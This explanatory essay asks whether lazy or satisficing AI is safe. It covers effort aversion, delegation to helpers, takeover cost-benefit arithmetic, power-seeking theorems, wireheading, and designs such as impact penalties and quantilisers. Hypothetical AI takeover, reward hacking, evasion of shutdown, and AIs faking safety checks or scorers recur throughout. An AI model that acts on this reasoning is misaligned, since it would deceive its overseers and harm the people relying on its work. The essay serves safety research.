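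One possible safeguard is a rule that expected utility must never fall below the threshold again. A commenter in the discussion warns that the AI would then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, because an agent that learns nothing new never has to lower its expectations.

### Allowed to change, but not obliged

In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it would only build, or turn itself into, an agent that thinks the same way in that respect. A paperclip maximiser is stable in what it values because it would build only other paperclip maximisers. A satisficer is reflectively consistent, meaning it would approve of building another satisficer, but it isn't reflectively stable because it might also approve of building a maximiser.

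Except in cases like Sally's, Armstrong's argument shows only that a satisficer has no objection to becoming a maximiser, not that it prefers to. Arbital's *Other-izing* gives the example of a satisficer that approves any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. It will approve of becoming a maximiser if it expects the maximising version of itself to achieve that, but it will also approve of staying as it is if that achieves 0.95 too.

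A satisficer's lack of objection to becoming a maximiser could still matter over time, because a maximiser would not normally agree to change back. Suppose a satisficer redesigns itself a hundred times, with a 1% chance each time of choosing a maximising design. It would have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of still being a satisficer at the end. Nobody knows the real probability, and it might be far lower, but if the change is permanent, the total risk grows with each redesign.

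The change could also be gradual. *Mild optimization*, another Arbital article, notes that many steps in thinking involve choosing from a list of good solutions, where taking the best one may be as easy as taking any other. A satisficer could start taking the best one at some of these steps without ever deciding to become a maximiser.

### An agent that does not become a maximiser

Armstrong later described agents that generally avoid becoming maximisers. In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), he considers an agent that wants its expected utility to fall within a range, so that too much is as bad as too little. A satisficer accepts anything a maximiser would do, because the result is at least as high as its threshold, but an agent with an upper limit may have to reject that result for being too high.

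In his example, three actions produce utilities of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants an expected utility between 4 and 6. One of the actions, each with equal probability, will become unavailable. The agent must decide in advance which action it would choose from each pair that could remain.

| Policy | From 0 and 5 | From 5 and 10 | From 10 and 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the higher | 5 | 10 | 10 | 8⅓ |
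| Always take the lower | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1⅔ |
| Circular | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Circular, the other way | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The other four policies that make a fixed choice from each pair average 3⅓ or 6⅔, so only the circular ones fall within the range. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to get rid of circular preferences, but here an agent has a reason to adopt them. It could instead choose at random, which also averages 5.

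An agent that avoids one bad design can still be unsafe or unstable. Armstrong says this agent is "highly unstable" and will usually turn itself into something else very quickly. It may also prefer ignorance. If it wants to be between 40% and 60% confident of something, it has a reason not to watch a video that would settle the matter.

An upper limit on expected utility does not keep the agent's plans modest either, because the agent can combine an extreme plan with deliberate inefficiency. Suppose it aims for an expected total of between 9 and 11 paperclips. It could build a factory capable of making a million and switch it on only if it wins a lottery with odds of one in 100,000. The expected total would be ten paperclips, even though the agent had built the factory. Armstrong concedes that in this respect the agent is no real improvement on a satisficer.

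### Handing over the work

Armstrong's argument and his exceptions all concern agents that stop once a result is good enough. An agent that dislikes effort may have a more direct reason to create something that isn't lazy. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a person who hates doing any more work than necessary. This person seems harmless until they see a reasonable chance of creating a servant who will do all their work from then on. A lazy AI might build such a servant. A shorter version of the argument on the same site adds that the AI wouldn't mind "curing" itself of laziness either, if the cure took little effort.

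The effort-averse agent that gained 10 points per paperclip stopped after five, having earned 50 points and lost 25 for effort. Making 500 paperclips itself would have taken 250,000 points of effort. Suppose it could instead build a helper to make them, and that it minded only its own effort. The 500 paperclips would be worth 5,000 points, so building the helper would beat stopping at five if it took less than 4,975 points of effort.

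Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument to an AI that doesn't mind work but stops when the job is done. Such an AI might find building a harder-working mind about as easy as doing the job itself. This version is much closer to Armstrong's argument and has the same weakness. The satisficer has no objection to building the helper, but no particular reason to if it can do the job alone.

Building an AI takes a lot of work, so an effort-averse AI that had to write a birthday poem would write it itself. Delegation becomes more attractive with bigger jobs, because the agent only has to build a helper once and the helper can keep working. It also becomes more attractive if the helper already exists, as when an AI can start a copy of another system with one command. The agents in the Hugging Face incident gave each other assignments, although nothing suggests that they did so to save effort.

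A helper can also outlast the purpose it was made for. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, Tim Tyler, who wrote the essay *Stopping Superintelligence*, argued that a simple way for a satisficer to reach its threshold is often to build a "minion" that gathers as many resources as it can. The minion may then carry on unsupervised after its maker is satisfied. Another commenter noted that the minion need not be a maximiser, or even very clever. A machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself could be extremely dangerous if nobody had given it a reason to stop.

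### Whose effort counts?

The delegation argument assumes that the only effort a lazy AI wants to limit is its own. People are often like this, and buy dishwashers to save themselves work. Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith, in *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, study a mathematical model in which agents share a task and each loses points for the work it does itself. Each agent wants the task finished but wants to contribute as little as possible, and they find that the agents tend to put work off. If a task needs three units of work within ten rounds, for example, an agent has a reason to do nothing at first and see whether the others will do it.

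An AI could instead dislike effort by anyone. If the paperclip maker counted a helper's effort exactly like its own, a helper no more efficient than itself would be useless. Together they could still earn at most 25 points after subtracting effort, and building the helper would reduce that. A helper that took half the effort per paperclip would make ten, worth 100 points, for 50 points of effort, leaving 50. The paperclip maker could earn only 25 alone, so it would build this helper if doing so took less than 25 points of effort. Disliking everyone's effort would make an AI more reluctant to delegate, but wouldn't stop it from building something more efficient than itself.

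In the comments on Henage's post, Garcia distinguished a penalty on energy use from a penalty on planning. The energy penalty should cover the energy an AI's helpers use, as long as the AI predicts it correctly. But an AI penalised only for its own planning could avoid the penalty by having another system do the planning.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a lazy AI's aversion to building something less lazy would hold in the long run. They accept that training could produce an AI that talks and behaves like a lazy person and turns down some obvious invitations to build a dangerous servant. But they expect this to be a "surface patch" that would fail as the AI grew more capable and modified itself, mainly because pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable basis for planning than pushing a little, not too much, and building nothing else that pushes harder. They say research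 on the problem has repeatedly taught this lesson, which the lazy person illustrates in simplified form. The claim is plausible for an AI that plans everything from a single principle. It is less clearly true of trained systems that rely on learned habits, and Yudkowsky and Soares offer no experiment that tests it.

### The risk of a disloyal successor

An AI that creates a more capable AI might put itself in danger. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) applies the usual arguments for AI risk to AIs themselves, arguing that if people have reason to fear a more capable AI with different goals, so does a less capable AI. He imagines a paperclip AI that builds a more powerful system to collect steel, and the new system then starts dismantling the paperclip AI's hardware.

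Giving the successor the same goal may not be enough. Suppose the paperclip AI values only paperclips that it makes itself, and gives its successor a copy of that goal. The successor will value only its own paperclips, so the two will compete for wire, and the successor will probably win. Salib, replying to comments on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, argued that an AI that rewrites its own code faces a similar danger, because it may also end up with different goals and would then not want to change back.

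Salib thinks much depends on the order in which an AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising that a successor could betray it, and making a successor share its goals. If it can improve itself before it sees the risk, it may go ahead. If it sees the risk before it can control a successor, it should hold back. Salib thinks the safer orders are much more likely, since people with ordinary intelligence can already see the risk but don't yet know how to make an AI share their goals. He therefore predicts that AI progress would pause at roughly human level if the decision were left to the AIs. The economist Joshua Gans had earlier made a similar case with formal models. Salib notes, however, that Gans assumed an AI could improve itself only by building specialised systems to gather power, and could not ensure that these shared its goals.

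His argument applies most directly to an AI held back by limited computation. Such an AI isn't trying to be lazy, so it would welcome a faster or cleverer version of itself if it could trust that version. Its only reason not to create one may be the risk that the successor would be disloyal.

The argument is less reassuring about the other kinds of laziness. A satisficer may accept a risk that a maximiser would refuse. Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of finishing a job itself and a 92% chance if it builds a successor. A maximiser will do the job itself, but a satisficer that needs only a 90% chance might do either. An effort-averse AI could see the danger and still skimp on checking its successor, because checking takes effort. The helper that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine only has to be harder-working than the AI, not more capable. If an AI wants ten paperclips and doesn't care who makes them,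 a copy without the aversion to effort would want the same thing and have no reason to compete with it.

An AI that takes shortcuts might not build a successor at all. If it can set the counter to ten, it has no use for a machine that makes paperclips. If someone guarded the counter, the AI might have a reason to get help, but only with reaching the counter. If its developers told it to build a better AI and judged the result by a test, it might build one that was good at passing the test.

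Salib's argument also concerns only what an AI would choose for itself. He acknowledges that people might create dangerous superintelligent systems without help from AI. A company whose AI was too lazy or cautious to improve itself could still replace it.

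## Would a lazy AI find taking over not worth the effort?

An AI could stay lazy, never build an AI that wasn't lazy, and still try to take control of the world if it thought the result was worth the effort. The effort required would depend on the AI's abilities, and the gain would depend on how well off it already was.

### What an AI would gain and lose

In a 2025 essay on when an AI would go rogue, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares the AI's best plan that involves seizing power with its best plan that doesn't. He gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She has about an even chance of getting away with it, and would then have to live abroad under a false identity. Whether she tries depends on how happy she is in her job, how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she dreads getting caught.

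For an AI, effort is one more reason to dislike what the plan involves, like the employee's distaste for lying. We can write the comparison as

Net gain = p × V(success) + (1 − p) × V(failure) − V(carrying on) − effort

where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds and V is how much the AI values each result.

Suppose an AI values achieving its goal at 1 and is already 99% sure of achieving it. Control of the world would make it 99.9% sure, because nobody could interfere any more. If it tries to take over and fails, people shut it down and it gets 0. With a 98% chance of success, an attempt is worth 0.98 × 0.999 = 0.979 on average, less than the 0.99 it already has. With a 99.5% chance, an attempt is worth 0.994, a gain of about 0.004. The AI would still not try if it valued avoiding the effort at more than 0.004, which would mean giving up a 0.4 percentage point increase in its chance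 of achieving its goal to avoid the work.

A more capable AI would be more likely to succeed and would find the work easier. The table shows the net gain for three AIs of increasing ability, with made-up figures for effort.

| Chance of success | Effort | Net gain if already 99% sure | Net gain if already 99.8% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.05 | −0.061 | −0.069 |
| 99.5% | 0.01 | −0.006 | −0.014 |
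| 99.9% | 0.001 | +0.007 | −0.001 |

For an AI that starts 99% sure, laziness changes the decision only in the middle row. The least able AI would hold back even if it weren't lazy, because it is too likely to fail, and the most able AI finds the work so easy that disliking it makes no difference.

The last column shows the effect of a safer starting position. An AI that is already 99.8% sure of achieving its goal can gain at most 0.001 from taking over, even if success is certain, so a very slight aversion to effort is enough to stop it. But an AI that expects people to replace it next month, and so has only a 50% chance of achieving its goal, would gain about 0.1, before accounting for effort, from an attempt with a 60% chance of success.

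All these figures are for a goal that the AI can nearly achieve without taking over. Omohundro's chess robot is different because it always wants another win. If it expects to win a million games when left alone and a trillion with the world's resources, then even a one in 10,000 chance of taking over is worth a hundred million wins. It would decide against trying only if it found the effort extremely unpleasant.

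A lot therefore depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value to the AI. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, works this out for an AI with an even chance of taking over the universe. If the AI values every unit of resources equally, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep the peace. But suppose its utility from having w dollars is

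u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

so that each extra dollar is worth about 1% less to it than the one before. It would then rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of the universe. Spread over time, that comes to a wage of about ten cents a day. An AI whose appetite faded 10,000 times more slowly would want about $1,000 a day, which might still be cheap for the work of a superintelligence.

This AI is more like someone who is easily satisfied than someone who dislikes effort, and being easily satisfied restrains it more. But this restraint has limits. Forethought points out that an AI that was much more easily satisfied would steal $10 if it was 99% sure of getting away with it, rather than work for a 51% chance of $394. If the AI is more confident that it can take over than that it will be paid, no wage will stop it from trying.

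### Slackers and megalomaniacs

titotal's case for a harmless lazy AI rests largely on everyday experience. People pretend to be ill to get a day off, try to look busy at work, and tick a box to say they have read the terms and conditions. A paperclip company probably employs several people like this, but almost certainly nobody who would conquer the world to make more paperclips. titotal thinks that this kind of slacking is orders of magnitude more common than megalomania, and that AI, which learns from human writing, is likely to go the same way.

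titotal also emphasises how hard conquest would be. One plan that titotal has analysed involves secretly developing two kinds of nanotechnology, which might be centuries away, and then killing everyone on Earth at the same moment. Making billions of dollars would be far easier. An AI worried about its own survival could put some money aside and hire people to protect it until everyone else found it less trouble to tolerate than to destroy. titotal expects it to stop there.

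The comparison with office workers is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost none of them could conquer the world if they tried. They belong in the top row of the table or far above it, with agents who would hold back anyway, so we can't infer from their restraint what they would do if taking over required only an afternoon's work and had a 99.9% chance of success.

People may also hold back for reasons unrelated to effort. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that most people wouldn't rule the world even if they could, because the prospect doesn't appeal to them. Forethought suggests that people rarely try largely because extra resources are worth less to them the more they have. If either explanation is right, an AI could be as lazy as a person and still lack what keeps people from trying to take over.

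An AI might share those reasons without being lazy. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused, on the grounds that its purpose was to save lives and end suffering. This is only an older model's response to an imaginary situation, but its stated reasons were moral and would apply however easy the plan was.

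The rarity of power-seeking is also less reassuring in AIs than in people. If one person in a million would seize power given the chance, the other 999,999 can usually stop them. A million copies of one AI model are much more alike, so if one copy would seize power, most of the others might too.

The AI that hires guards shows that a lazy agent may still seek some power. If the guards raise its chance of achieving its goal from 99% to 99.5%, it gains 0.005, perhaps with little work or risk. Later it might buy the company that runs its computers, for similar reasons. Each step could be worth the effort even though conquering the world from scratch would not be. titotal may be right that the AI would soon have enough, but that depends on whether the steps make it safer or alarm people into trying to shut it down.

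### The genie question

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a genie that tempts unambitious people into wiping out malaria. As a safeguard, the genie lists every unforeseen side effect of a wish, starting with the ones the wisher would care about most.

The genie removes almost everything that might hold the person back. Making a wish takes no effort, it can't fail, and nobody has to do anything unpleasant. The person's choice then depends only on how much they would like the world to be different, and most people would like it to be different in some ways. They had seemed unambitious because they had never had an easy way to get what they wanted.

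Carlsmith describes a superintelligence in much the same position. If it could take over very easily and in many different ways, it would hardly need to worry about failure, and it could probably avoid most of the things it disliked doing. It would then take over if it preferred the result even slightly to its best alternative. The same reasoning applies to effort, since an AI with a thousand possible routes need only consider the work the easiest one requires. Carlsmith thinks it worryingly plausible that a superintelligence could have this much power, but he also thinks people may well be able to prevent it.

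Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI with one unsatisfied preference is still unsatisfied, even if its other preferences are met. Suppose an AI wants ten paperclips, a tidy database and as many digits of pi as possible. The first two are easy to satisfy, but it can always compute more digits of pi. For an AI with hundreds of wants to find taking over not worth the effort, every want that the world's resources would help with has to be easy to satisfy.

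But wishing malaria away is not the same as taking over the world. The genie example shows that people want large changes that take no effort, but it doesn't show that they would accept large harms to get them. Someone might wish malaria away but refuse any wish that would also take away everyone else's control of their future. Whether an AI would refuse such a wish depends on its values, and laziness would give it no reason to.

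### Would a satisficer seek power?

Alexander Turner argued in 2021 that satisficers, AIs content with any good-enough result, would still tend to seek power. His argument extended his earlier theorems about keeping options open. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved a more general result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

They use the video game Pac-Man, whose hero eats his way round a maze while avoiding ghosts. In a simple version, he can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 points, but we don't know which is worth what, so there are six possibilities. Turner's satisficer chooses at random among the endings whose points reach its threshold.

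With a threshold of 10, Pac-Man accepts only one ending, which is death in two of the six possibilities. With a threshold of 5, he accepts two endings. Death is one of them in four of the six possibilities, and he then chooses it half the time. With a threshold of 0, he accepts any ending and chooses death a third of the time. Lowering the threshold therefore doesn't make him more likely to choose death. Averaged over the six possibilities, his chance stays at one in three, because two of the three endings require him to stay alive.

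If gaining power let an AI bring about a million outcomes for every one it could bring about without power, then by the same reasoning it would seek power almost every time. Turner and Tadepalli show that this holds even if the agent doesn't strictly maximise, as long as each setting of the agent that leads it away from power can be rearranged into several that lead it towards power.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Turner's satisficer chooses at random from a complete list of outcomes it could bring about, and it must be skilled enough to reach whichever one it chooses. Simon's satisficer instead takes the first acceptable option it finds, which will often be an ordinary one close at hand. Choosing outcomes at random is also very different from acting at random. A ghost would soon catch a Pac-Man who moved at random, but a Pac-Man who had chosen a random ending would usually have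 to survive to reach it.

The theorem doesn't represent effort aversion well. Turner's satisficer considers only how much each outcome is worth, so it will use any amount of effort to reach one that is good enough. We could subtract the effort each outcome takes from its value, but the theorem then shuffles the totals among the outcomes. An agent for which conquest takes little effort and lying still takes a lot would get the same weight as an agent for which the reverse is true.

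Thorstad objects to the shuffling itself, because an agent acts on the values it has, and we can learn little about what it will do from how it would act if someone swapped those values around. Turner accepts that the theorems don't account for how people specify goals, and points out that they don't cover a system that imitates people, because it has a built-in bias towards what people do. That exception could matter for language models, which learn a lot from human writing, though developers now also train them heavily in other ways.

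Thorstad invents a place called Dreamland to show what is wrong with counting options. An AI can enter Dreamland whenever it likes but can never leave, and once inside it can move freely between a huge number of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. If there are enough of these states, the theorem implies that most agents will prefer Dreamland to the rest of the world. Anyone worried about AI could then simply tell it about Dreamland. A defender of the theorem might answer that a clever AI would see that one way of counting sheep is much like another. Thorstad sympathises with that answer, but if it is right, the number of options open to an AI isn't a good guide to what it will choose.

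Turner's result shows that an agent isn't necessarily safe just because it has low standards. If most of the plans that would satisfy it involve gaining power, it needs some other reason to avoid those plans.

### The Lebowski theorem

An AI that wanted to avoid hard work might not need to act on the outside world at all. In 2018 the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach suggested on Twitter that no superintelligent AI would "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the slacker hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. An AI rewarded for each paperclip could turn the planet into paperclips, or it could change the number on the counter that records them and then do nothing else. Researchers call it wireheading when an agent takes control of its own reward signal in this way instead of earning the reward.

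The Lebowski theorem isn't a mathematical theorem. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a blog post about it, describes Bach's tweet as tongue-in-cheek and finds a forerunner in Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*. In Lem's future, a simple machine does as it is told, but a clever one first works out whether it would be easier to do the job or get out of it. Some computers pretend to be stupid so that people will leave them alone.

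Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, makes a serious case for a similar conclusion. He imagines an AI solving a sliding puzzle, in which it has to put eight numbered tiles in order by moving one at a time into an empty space. Its utility function is

u = 100 − n if the tiles are in order, and −n if they are not

where n is the number of steps it has taken. If two moves are enough, the best it can do is 98. But if the AI can rewrite its own utility function, it can replace the formula with one that always gives infinity. No arrangement of tiles can beat that, so it makes the change and never touches the puzzle again.

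Menezes argues that designers can't prevent this, because a superintelligence will by definition get round any lock people can devise. He makes an exception for AI that arises from open-ended evolution. Evolution weeds out creatures that stop trying to survive and reproduce, so such an AI would keep trying to survive, and people couldn't control it.

Menezes also thinks the dangerous designed AIs are those clever enough to threaten people but not yet clever enough to get at their own utility function. The better people protect that function, the longer an AI stays in this range, and it might even set off an evolutionary process before it gets through the protection. If he is right, trying to stop AI from cheating could make it more dangerous.

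### Would an AI want to hack its reward?

In Menezes's example, whether the AI accepts the rewrite depends on which formula it uses to judge it. Suppose the rewrite takes one step and leaves the puzzle unsolved. The AI's original formula scores that at −1, which is much worse than 98. The rewrite looks attractive only under the new formula, so an AI that cares about the tiles will refuse it, just as Omohundro's chess robot refuses to take up draughts.

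An AI that instead cared about receiving a high score, whatever the state of the puzzle, would treat the formula as something else to adjust, like the tiles. So the Lebowski theorem applies to agents that want reward itself, and training may not produce such agents. Turner and Tadepalli note that reward changes an AI's behaviour during training but need not become what the AI wants. An AI trained to win at chess might end up wanting to win, or wanting something that went along with winning, such as a board full of its own pieces. Similarly, many people spend years on difficult projects when they could get more immediate pleasure from drugs.

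Defenders of the theorem reasonably reply that if an AI can understand what it means to win a game of chess, and care about that rather than the number on its scoreboard, then it should be just as easy to make an AI that cares about what its designers meant. But an AI can have a definite goal in the world that its designers didn't intend. For example, an AI that wants a board full of its own pieces wouldn't be satisfied by changing the number on its scoreboard, even though nobody asked it to fill the board.

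Hacking the reward may not be easy or harmless, either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face put great effort into fooling a scorer that would have passed many of them anyway. If breaking into another company's computers is the easiest way to get a high score, an AI that follows the Lebowski theorem will do it.

Suppose, though, that an AI does want reward and manages to set it to the maximum. It may then want to keep it there. Its owners will soon notice that it has stopped working and will probably switch it off. If it counts each day at maximum reward as one point and expects to be switched off after a week, leaving people alone is worth seven points. If taking control would let it run for another thousand years, even a 1% chance of success is worth about 3,650. People have no reason to keep the wireheaded AI running, so it has much more to gain from taking over than the AI that was 99%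 sure of its goal.

This depends on how far ahead the AI looks. If it cares only about the next hour, it will do nothing to take over. Carlsmith argues more generally that an AI gains nothing from power it would have no time to use.

Changing its own expectations so that it felt certain nobody would switch it off would also fail, even if it seemed easier, for the same reason as rewriting the puzzle formula. The AI would judge the change by its current expectations, and it currently expects that feeling safe won't stop anyone from switching it off. An AI careless enough to damage itself while making the change might do no harm, unless it had already built another system to guard its reward.

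If a wireheaded AI did nothing, its developers would treat it as a failed product and try again, making the reward harder to reach. They would do this whether or not they cared about safety, because nobody can sell an AI that does nothing. The Lebowski theorem may describe some AIs that people build along the way, but developers will not keep them.

### Harm without ambition

An AI can be too lazy to conquer the world and still get people killed. If it is asked to review the safety of a chemical plant and writes a convincing report without checking the valves, it puts the people living nearby in danger. titotal imagines a charity asking an AI to improve a region's health statistics, which the AI does by finding clever ways to get people to misreport deaths. On a larger scale, governments might put such systems in charge of important decisions and see every official measure improve while the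 country got worse.

Faked work can be hard to spot from the results. Suppose an AI is assigned 10,000 safety checks a year, and one in 200 would reveal a dangerous fault. If it does every check properly, it finds 50 faults. If it fakes 5% of the checks, it finds about 47 or 48, which looks like an ordinary year, and misses two or three dangerous faults. It could miss more, because an AI that is saving effort will fake the most laborious checks, and faults in hard-to-reach places may be the ones nobody else has noticed.

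People often catch each other's negligence because they are negligent in different ways. If one inspector doesn't look behind the boiler, a second may. But copies of the same AI model will probably all skip that check, both at this plant and at every other plant that uses the model.

Users sometimes misjudge what an AI has done for them. In a 2025 METR study, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people who misjudge their own speed that badly could easily fail to notice that an AI had skipped a few checks.

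titotal sees one advantage in all this. Terrorists who relied on a lazy, flattering AI to design a weapon might end up with something that impressed them and barely worked. But they would have to be unable to tell good work from bad, and the people who rely on AI for safety checks may be in the same position.

Some of those checks will be on other AIs. METR's investigators already had to leave much of the reading to AI systems when they examined the Hugging Face incident. A lazy monitor that approves what it hasn't read could make it easier for a more ambitious AI to take over. In the example at the start of this section, an AI with a 98% chance of success would be worse off trying to take over than not trying. If careless monitoring raised its chance to 99.5%, it would be better off trying, provided it was not too lazy itself.

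## Could laziness be built in as a safety measure?

An advanced AI might not be lazy by nature, or its laziness might not restrain it in the right way, but designers could try to build in a kind of laziness that does. The main proposals differ in what they limit.

| Design | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Effort penalty | The energy, time or computation the AI uses |
| Impact penalty | How much the AI changes the world, or its own power over the world |
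| Quantiliser | How far the AI's choices depart from ordinary ones |
| Aspiration-based agent | How much the AI tries to achieve |
| Episode-bound agent | How far ahead the AI looks |

### Penalising effort

Henage suggested that, at any time, half of an AI's remaining utility should depend on not overworking in the next hour. An AI that doesn't overwork in the first hour has secured 50% of the utility it can ever get. After two such hours it has 75%, and after three 87.5%. After ten, less than 0.1% is left, so any reward for finishing a job then must be less than 0.1% of the total.

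This amounts to extreme impatience. A plot that needs a month of hard work puts half of everything at risk in its first hour, for a reward worth almost nothing. One commenter similarly suggested that a strong preference for quick results would make a treacherous AI act too early. But an AI this impatient would have just as little reason to spend a month on useful research.

Garcia's version would predict how many joules each possible goal takes to reach. He imagined an AI that values smiling faces. It could make people smile by speaking kindly to them or by wiring up their facial muscles. The wiring takes far more energy, so the energy penalty would favour kind words. A penalty on planning would favour simple plans, which people might also find easier to understand.

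An effort penalty helps in the smiles example because the horrible plan happens to take more work. If an AI has to reduce the number of people with cancer, curing them may take decades of research and killing them much less work, so the penalty makes killing them more attractive. The penalty depends on the AI's effort, not on the harm its plan causes. Sending the command that opens a dam's floodgates takes far less energy than boiling a litre of water (about 335,000 joules), but the released water can do far more harm.

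### Penalising impact

An impact penalty is aimed at the result instead. One version, attainable utility preservation, comes from Alexander Turner's work on power-seeking. It compares what the AI could achieve after an action with what it could achieve after doing nothing, using a set of goals that the AI doesn't actually have:

Penalty(action) = average of |Vᵢ(after the action) − Vᵢ(after doing nothing)|

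where Vᵢ is how well the AI could then achieve goal i.

Suppose the AI's job is to make ten paperclips and the only other goal in the set is making staples. If it does nothing, it will still be able to make 1,000 staples. Bending ten paperclips uses enough wire for 20 staples, so the penalty is 20. Buying a wire factory would let it make a million staples, so the penalty is 999,000. The purchase might take only a phone call, so an effort penalty would barely discourage it.

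*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses this penalty as one item in a ranked list. Waiting for people's decisions and telling the truth rank above low impact, and the assigned task comes last. The paper proves that, in a simplified model, the best policy always takes the option with the least impact and works on the task only as far as the higher-ranked items allow. It does not test this on a working system.

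The penalty also has to measure the right things. If it counts only the AI's own abilities, it may miss power that the AI gives to a helper. And some jobs are supposed to have large effects, so a penalty on changes to the world that was strong enough to prevent any catastrophe might also prevent a cure for malaria.

### Choosing at random from the better options

A quantiliser needs no definition of effort or impact. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in a 2016 paper, written while she was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. It works in three steps:

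1. Start with a "base distribution", a list of actions and how likely each one is in ordinary behaviour, such as that of a human employee.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility and keep only the best fraction, q, of that behaviour.
3. Choose at random among those that remain, in proportion to how likely they were to begin with.

Suppose an employee who has to get hold of paperclips would do one of four things.

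| Action | Expected paperclips | Employee | Quantiliser with q = 0.1 | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bend wire by hand | 10 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Buy some boxes | 1,000 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Hire a machine | 100,000 | 9.9% | 99% | 0% |
| Rob a warehouse | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |

The quantiliser usually hires the machine, so it does much better than the typical employee. It is also ten times as likely as the employee to commit a robbery, but never more than ten times, because keeping the best tenth can multiply the probability of an action by at most ten. In general,

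Expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary behaviour

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the design, adds that quantilisers get the best results of any strategy that keeps to this kind of limit. The limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely to be safe, but someone who searches for the best apple using a faulty test might end up choosing from only bad ones.

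Quantilisation also addresses Armstrong's argument that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser. Handing control to a maximiser is a good way to reach a threshold, but if ordinary people hardly ever do it, a quantiliser will rarely do it either. *Mild optimization* therefore treats quantilisation as possible progress towards an AI that stays mild when it redesigns itself. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2016, because many people hand work to AI agents every day, and a base distribution that copies them will include that.

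### Small risks, many choices

The guarantee applies to each choice, and an AI makes a great many. Suppose ordinary behaviour has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe each time. With q = 0.01, the quantiliser's risk is at most 100 times as high, or one in 10,000. If it makes 10,000 independent choices at that limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

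Ordinary behaviour would have about a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over the same number of choices. The quantiliser's true risk could be well below the limit, since a catastrophic action needn't rank among the best 1%. But the actions people most fear from an AI, such as seizing resources, are likely to score well.

A commenter on Henage's post gave a related example, in which an AI has a one in 1,000 chance of taking the next step towards building a bomb each time it acts. If the bomb takes ten steps, the AI will finish building it after 10,000 actions on average.

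Quantilising whole plans would be safer than quantilising each step separately. Suppose an employee has a one in 1,000 chance of taking each of ten bomb-making steps, so the chance of taking all ten is 10⁻³⁰. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 that picks each step separately can raise each chance to one in ten, and the chance of all ten to 10⁻¹⁰. If it picks a whole plan instead, it can raise the chance of all ten only to 10⁻²⁸. But this requires knowing how likely people are to follow an entire plan, and the number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length.

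A quantiliser's safety also depends on its base distribution, because it comes from drawing on ordinary behaviour rather than from choosing at random. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines quantilisers in a way that suits the kind of theorem Turner used for satisficers. If the base distribution made every outcome equally likely, and most outcomes took a lot of power to reach, a quantiliser would usually seek power. Taylor also showed that quantilisers do badly in repeated games, and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

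### How quantilisers have done in tests

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when quantilising beats simply imitating people. Suppose the AI's score leaves out some kinds of harm, and this hidden harm costs k points on average in ordinary behaviour. A quantiliser's true result is then at least its average score minus k/q. With k = 1 and made-up scores:

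| Strategy | Average score | Most it can lose to hidden harm | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| Quantiliser with q = 0.1 | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| Quantiliser with q = 0.01 | 90 | 100 | −10 |

A little selectivity helps, but a lot ruins the guarantee. The formula also assumes that any error in the score is an overestimate. If the score can also underestimate good actions, either imitation or maximising offers the better guarantee.

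Carey then tested quantilisers in three simulations, each with a misleading score. In one, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line, but its score depended on how far right it was. In another, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forwards, but scored points for leaning forwards. The third was a pinball game in which a player could accumulate points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilisers learned from the best of several hundred or several thousand human attempts.

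The maximisers cheated in all three simulations. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot fell on its face, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilisers did better than the maximisers every time, but they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and only at q = 0.01. In the other two they did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the one case where the theory offered a guarantee.

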